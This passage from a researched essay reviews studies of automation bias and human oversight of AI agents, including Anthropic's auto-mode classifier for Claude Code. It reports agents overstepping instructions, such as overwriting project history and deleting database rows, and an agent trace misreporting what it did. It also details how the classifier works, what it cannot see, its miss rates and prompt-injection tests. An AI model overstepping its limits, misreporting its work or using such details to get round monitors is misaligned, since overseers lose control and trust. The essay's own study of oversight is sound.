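Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for reporting breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a category suggested by what appeared to be an AI system, though Sánchez notes that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

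| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the system's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

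The study did not test anyone without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Its results therefore don't show how much of the gap of about 60 points for inexperienced radiologists came from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm. If these radiologists could have rated half of the images correctly by themselves, right suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they could have rated only 30% correctly, right suggestions added about 50 points and wrong ones took away about 10.

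A pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, compared mammogram readings with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first worked alone, and six weeks later they used a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the tool failed to mark, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

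Readers raised fewer false alarms with the tool, even on normal images that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these images, up from 21% when they worked alone. In one example, the tool gave its three marks suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that image without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers may also have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, their criterion would have shifted while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stayed the same.

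Eye tracking showed that readers paid slightly less visual attention to the cancers that the tool had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second on those images compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This is consistent with automation bias, but the change is small compared with the 32-point fall in the share of cancers caught. Some readers may have looked at the right place and decided that an unmarked area was probably harmless.

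False alarms from an AI can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without the AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% either way. With so few readers at each level, one or two unusual people could have produced much of this difference.

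### Recruiters and lenders who knew about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would resist an AI system after learning that it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

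The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well or repaid more. One group of professionals chose without AI. A second got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

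People were no more likely to follow the system programmed for fairness than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The Commission has published two accurate summaries of the experiment. The EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were equally likely to follow either system.

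The AI's weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those using the fair system did not favour women, but their bias over nationality remained. Those using the generic system discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Oversight can therefore fail even when people often reject the machine's recommendations. If they do so for reasons unrelated to its errors, they don't remove those errors and may add new ones.

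The experiment's rewards also discouraged fairness. Following either system would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did, and the generic system was somewhat better at predicting how applicants performed. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They knew what was wrong with the system and could overrule it, but they had little reason to. Fitting intentions were probably the missing condition among those that Sterz and colleagues list for effective oversight.

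### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could choose whether to consult an AI system. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

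Participants with AI could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles and could ignore its answers.

| Puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
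| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, when the chatbot gave participants a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have thought of the same wrong answer without help. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it also includes puzzles for which nobody opened the chat. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

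Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term may be too strong for some of what they observed. Someone who has found chatbots reliable has a reason to trust one with a short puzzle, and because the instructions were hidden, they gave participants no warning that this one would be wrong so often. The experiments also did not record how much thought people put into their answers.

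The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, but they were about as likely to follow wrong advice (72.3%) as people with unlimited time (74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, time pressure did seem to make people more likely to adopt a wrong answer than to overrule it and solve the puzzle, but the estimate was very imprecise.

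Payment and feedback made a larger difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious, with a signal detection sensitivity of about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the other group.

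Participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of money and feedback, and the same participants did much better on the puzzle they answered without AI, so they may simply have tried harder. Experience with a system may not be enough if people don't know the results. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

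### One dangerous command among many prompts

A person who gets advice on a puzzle still has to write the answer, whereas one click at a coding agent's approval prompt lets the action happen. Anthropic tested how people respond to these prompts before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier decides which actions may go ahead. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text had changed.

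The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the figures Anthropic published, it is possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to notice those commands as any others, so they mostly noticed commands that auto mode would have caught anyway.

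Testers also refused less often later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who approves everything quickly may get through more prompts in a session, so the late group could have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic does not say that it chose the command's position at random. To separate fatigue from carelessness, an experimenter would need to assign the position at random or plant several commands for each tester.

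Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often Claude Code's real users refuse prompts of all kinds, their sensitivity would have been about 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 after 50 prompts. A sensitivity of 0.2 is close to no ability to tell the two apart. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test either. A classifier could stop 89% of dangerous commands while also blocking half of the harmless ones, and few programmers would want to use it.

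Because there were so many testers, the main figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is harder to know how well the result applies to ordinary work. A programmer with a real database to lose has more reason to read the prompt than a tester in a disposable environment, who may assume that nothing there matters. Programmers also know their own code and would more easily notice a command that is out of place. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real one may look routine. Nobody has measured which of these influences is stronger.

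Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. Outside firms ran some of the other tests in that announcement, but those tested the classifier, not the people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. The 13.6% figure for human reviewers comes only from Anthropic, and the announcement does not list the commands, which an outside team would need to repeat the study.

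The study is still good evidence that people working through a stream of prompts can approve something plainly dangerous, as most of these testers did. It is weaker evidence for exactly how large auto mode's advantage is in real projects.

### Making people think first

People may accept a wrong suggestion because they see it before they have thought about the question. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept the machine's answer. In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong.

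One experiment tested three forms of cognitive forcing. The first made people choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change it. The second made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked. People accepted wrong suggestions significantly less often with cognitive forcing than with simpler designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

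Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced these mistakes most. A company that picks the design users like best may therefore pick one that prevents fewer mistakes. On average, the designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, and Shaw and Nave found that such people were already less likely to follow a faulty chatbot. Cognitive forcing may therefore give the least help to the people most likely to accept a machine's errors.

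A forcing design also takes time on every suggestion, including the correct ones. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and the design adds 20 seconds to each. If it raises the number of errors caught from four to six, the user spends about five and a half hours to catch two more errors. That may be worthwhile for diagnoses or payments, but it isn't for font changes. A designer could limit the requirement to serious decisions, provided the system can recognise them in advance.

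A coding agent could use the same idea by asking the programmer what a deletion will remove before showing its own description. The question would have been useful to Grigorev, who thought his command would delete only duplicates. But a programmer asked this 50 times a day would probably start typing anything to dismiss the prompt.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Experiments have given little support to designers' common hope that people would catch more errors if the machine explained its answers. Fok and Weld propose a theory to make sense of the earlier, conflicting results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Even a clear and accurate account of the machine's reasoning may not do this.

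A system may label a hotel review as fake and highlight the words that most influenced the label. The user knows why the system chose the label but still cannot tell whether the review is fake. If a system instead claims that a contract allows cancellation within 30 days and points to the clause, the user can read the clause and check the claim. Fok and Weld think that most decisions in these studies resemble the hotel review, and that for many tasks no kind of explanation can make the answer easy to verify.

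Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a related idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Some researchers had treated overreliance (accepting wrong answers) as an unavoidable result of how people think. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the cost of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Write *q* for the chance that the machine is wrong, *V* for the value of correcting an error, and *k* for the cost of the check. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when:

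*q* × *V* > *k*

Suppose a correct answer earns 20 cents and the machine is wrong one time in ten. A check is worth 2 cents on average. If the person values their time at $12 an hour, a 30-second check costs 10 cents, so they are better off accepting the answer. An explanation that cuts the check to five seconds lowers the cost to about 1.7 cents, which makes checking just worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible person might use an explanation that makes checking quick enough and ignore one that doesn't.

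In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Its explanation could show a proposed route, which people could check instead of solving the maze themselves. In hard mazes, such explanations reduced overreliance, because checking the route saved a lot of work. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit almost as quickly themselves. Explanations that were harder to use were less effective, and people relied less on wrong answers when they stood to earn more for being right.

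A maze suits this account unusually well because a person who checks the whole route knows whether it is right. People can seldom be that sure after checking an explanation of an agent's work. The account also assumes that people have a reasonable idea of how often the machine is wrong. Someone who thinks an agent makes one mistake in 10,000 actions will consider even a quick check a waste of time, and without checking, they may never find out if that estimate is wrong.

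### Reviewing what an agent did

Agents usually leave a trace, a record of their plan, actions and reasons that the user can read afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people could find errors in these traces and whether a better design would help. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and a person can watch, edit its plan or take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

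In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. One was to add a pizza to an online order, and one of nine completed attempts went wrong. Another was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct figure.

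The trace was too long for most people to read closely, so many looked mainly at the final answer and investigated only if it seemed odd. One participant noticed that the agent was not using an official website but decided to trust it anyway. The trace could also be inaccurate. In the pizza order that went wrong, it listed three added items when the basket held only two, and the participant believed it.

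The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary briefly described the result, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Wrong results recognised | Right results recognised | Average time per task |
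|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price, which a chart of the steps hides. On average, participants liked the specification most, with the flowchart third and the original full trace last. But when eight of the participants ranked the designs by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first because of its detail.

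For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Users could click a requirement to see the matching text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the results were wrong.

Participants gave 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the old interface.

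When participants caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that they were right with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The new interface may therefore have made checking quicker but also made people more confident in wrong results, though with 12 participants these differences are only suggestive.

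The green check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements and notes by hand but followed the agent's trace, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A user who trusted the mark was relying on the agent to check itself. The interface made the agent's evidence easier to look at, but users still had to go back to the web to find out whether it was complete. Many participants repeated the task themselves, but several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

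Experimenters who plant errors have to decide in advance what counts as an error, and these participants did not always agree on that. One saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought five was probably good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

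## What usage records show about checking

A company that sells an AI agent can record what its customers approve, refuse and interrupt across millions of sessions. Most of the published records come from Anthropic, which sells the product it studies and chooses what to release.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

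Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". On this view, the rise in interruptions suggests that they are actively monitoring the agent.

The same figures are also consistent with a decline in oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, and the records don't show whether they were watching. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue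 alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in about three turns out of 100.

Anthropic reports the trends in interruptions and automatic approval separately, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who auto-approve everything. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users have not stopped monitoring, but Anthropic would need to know which turns contained errors to show that these users catch as many as before.

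Most turns are short enough to watch. The median lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January. That is longer than even a motivated person can watch for a rare fault, which Bainbridge puts at half an hour.

Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that sorted the records sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not.

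People may also step in less because the agent needs less help. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### When the agent asks

Claude Code also stops on its own to consult the user, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or to get approval before an action (11%).

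Asking the user is the third option in Horvitz's calculation. Unlike a fixed approval prompt, the question can come when the agent is unsure. But an agent that is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Even a good question doesn't help if the user misunderstands the situation, as Grigorev did.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

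Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. An earlier Anthropic post put prompt approval at 93%. Users may have become less careful between the two reports, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

The plan figure makes it unlikely that the 97% is explained by users accepting whatever an agent proposes. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests why users push back on plans. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan is mostly about what to do, so users have opinions about it, while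 a shell command is mostly about how to do it, which they have already left to the agent.

People usually have one plan to read before the work starts, when changing course is easy, whereas commands come one after another. Each instruction in these sessions led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changes, a perfectly careful user would produce these same rates, so the difference doesn't show that people check plans 13 times as carefully. A user may also reject a plan that has no errors because they had a new idea while reading it. As with the approval rates earlier, we can't judge how well people check without knowing how many problems there were to find.

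The 97% also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. Users can write rules that permanently allow a type of command, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Many of these rules are broad. A rule that allows anything beginning with `python`, for example, also allows any Python program that deletes files. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have a rule like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Between about a quarter and a half of active users therefore had a rule that allowed nearly anything. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

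A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Without an automated check, the users in these sessions would often have had no check at all.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a series of checks, which Anthropic described in an engineering post:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or the output of a command, a separate probe looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has hidden there to redirect the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent sees.
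2. When the agent proposes an action, the software compares it with a fixed list of harmless ones, such as reading and searching, and with the user's own rules. Matching actions go ahead. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as the Python one.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
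5. If the first pass objects, a second pass considers the same action at length and can overrule the objection.
6. If the second pass also objects, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask, the program ends.

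The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

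The second pass makes auto mode much less annoying but also less strict. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first pass missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

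In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Grigorev's case would have been harder to catch, because he had agreed to the deletion and a classifier that doesn't see the results of commands would not have detected that the list of things to delete had changed. Anthropic said that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

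The company has since given the classifier more information. For instance, the classifier now receives the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To take those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had set a different default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to switch it on, though Anthropic planned to change this within about a month. On October 22 Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the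 same three plans, and that administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before their default changed.

The October step extends auto mode to people who aren't programmers. In its February study, Anthropic noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run code and see whether it works, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. An automated check may be more useful to people who can't judge the actions themselves, but they are also less able to notice what the check misses.

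Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepts that constant approval prompts won't make people behave safely and that auto mode works better. But he notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test automated review with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode had little left to block, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of automated review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer switched on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly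 before Anthropic published the results.

### Whether auto mode reduced harm

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

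This is the only published comparison of harm in real use, but it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. It doesn't give the rate of harm among all sessions, which could be higher in auto mode. For example, if the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those would be 63 harmful sessions. If it flagged 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would be 72, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to rule this out.

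Users also chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or had less to lose. The bias could also favour manual approval, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer, so each session contains more actions that could go wrong. A model graded the transcripts, so the result depends on how well it could tell what the user had wanted. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not make serious accidents more common, but it cannot show that auto mode cut them by more than half.

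### A company that doubled its output

People who stop approving each action usually expect to check the finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines that later check at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by how many pull requests each engineer merged (added to the shared code) per month. Developers used Cursor and Claude Code with no limit on spending. The company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis.

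The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate is a gain of 46%.

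The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

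These percentages look different when converted into amounts of work. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards:

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| None | 11 | about 99 |

Together, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that only the author had looked at rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

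An attentive reviewer may approve a pull request without comment because it needs none or because an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points. But the median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so one would expect a careful reviewer to find more to say. Among pull requests that did receive comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass human review rather than by reviewing faster.

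Quality at the company did not fall suddenly. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence that much of the lost review had not been catching faults that show up quickly. It is weaker evidence about security holes, or about code that nobody will understand in two years. The researchers had no records of outages or other incidents. Reviewers also read code to learn how it works.

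Two other sources suggest that this company is not a complete exception. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for those with traces was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", the contributors with the most signs of automation, dropped below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their work already received less review than other people's.

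Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that some teams adopt AI review because a growing number of pull requests leaves them with too much to read, though the study's correlations cannot establish the cause.

### Two answers to habitual approval

Anthropic responds to habitual approval by asking people for approval much less often. Its best argument is that people mostly weren't doing the checking it gives up. Its paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and many real users had already switched the prompts off or written rules to avoid them. Unlike a person, a classifier doesn't get tired after 50 prompts. According to Anthropic, auto mode refused something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company where engineers had been tempted to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic also opposes rules that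 would require a person to approve every action. It argues that these would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will stay in that position. An overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, understand the work and be willing to question it. They argue that long use of automation weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent could also get worse. If a company trains its models on approvals as a sign of good work, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent summary teaches the model to write fluent summaries. The model then becomes harder to check, and the next reviewer approves even more.

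Their position paper presents this loop as a possibility, and its evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, small studies and people's own reports. But Anthropic's records give some support to the idea that skill matters. In sessions that ran into trouble, users whom a classifier rated as experts at the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The ratings were based partly on whether users corrected the agent, so rescuing a session may itself have raised a user's rating.

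Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both designers and employers. An agent could ask users to write down their own view before showing its recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval rests on. It could also finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the user judges them as a whole. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also give the checking to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and drop targets that reward volume. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these remedies and acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

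Anthropic could reply that much of this assumes an employer with staff to rotate, while a programmer working alone is both the user and the overseer. People also dislike friction, as participants did in the cognitive forcing experiment, and Claude Code's users can leave a demanding mode with a keystroke. The anonymous company's experience also suggests that separating roles is not enough, since its reviewers had not written the code and yet commented on a smaller share of it once the volume had tripled. But the company had also set the kind of output target that Mitchell and colleagues would remove.

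Mitchell and colleagues can fairly reply that beating people who click through one-line prompts is a low standard, because the prompts were badly designed for checking. They argue that better tools alone cannot cure fatigue or make up for a user who doesn't understand the system. They support automated checks only for properties that don't require judgement. Auto mode's classifier has to judge whether "clean up the PR" covers a particular deletion, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred in decisions of this kind.

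When Anthropic described auto mode, the classifier that reviewed the agent's actions ran on a Claude model, so the same company had trained both the agent and its reviewer. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't remove blind spots that the two models may share. Outsiders can seldom assess this kind of independence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed how the system recorded its actions, but only four clearly showed whether an independent party had validated the results. The study covered only public material, so some systems may have had better checks than it found.

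The two sides agree more about dangerous actions than about routine ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need it. They differ on whether someone who has left the routine actions to a classifier will be able to judge the dangerous ones. After repeated refusals, auto mode returns control to a user who may not have followed the last hundred steps. A trial could test this by randomly assigning programmers to auto mode or to regular review of batched changes, then planting a harmful command at such a handover several months later, but nobody has published one.

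## What users say about how they check

Usage records seldom show people's reasons, so researchers have to ask about them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers had not planned this, but confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk.

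### Four kinds of oversight work

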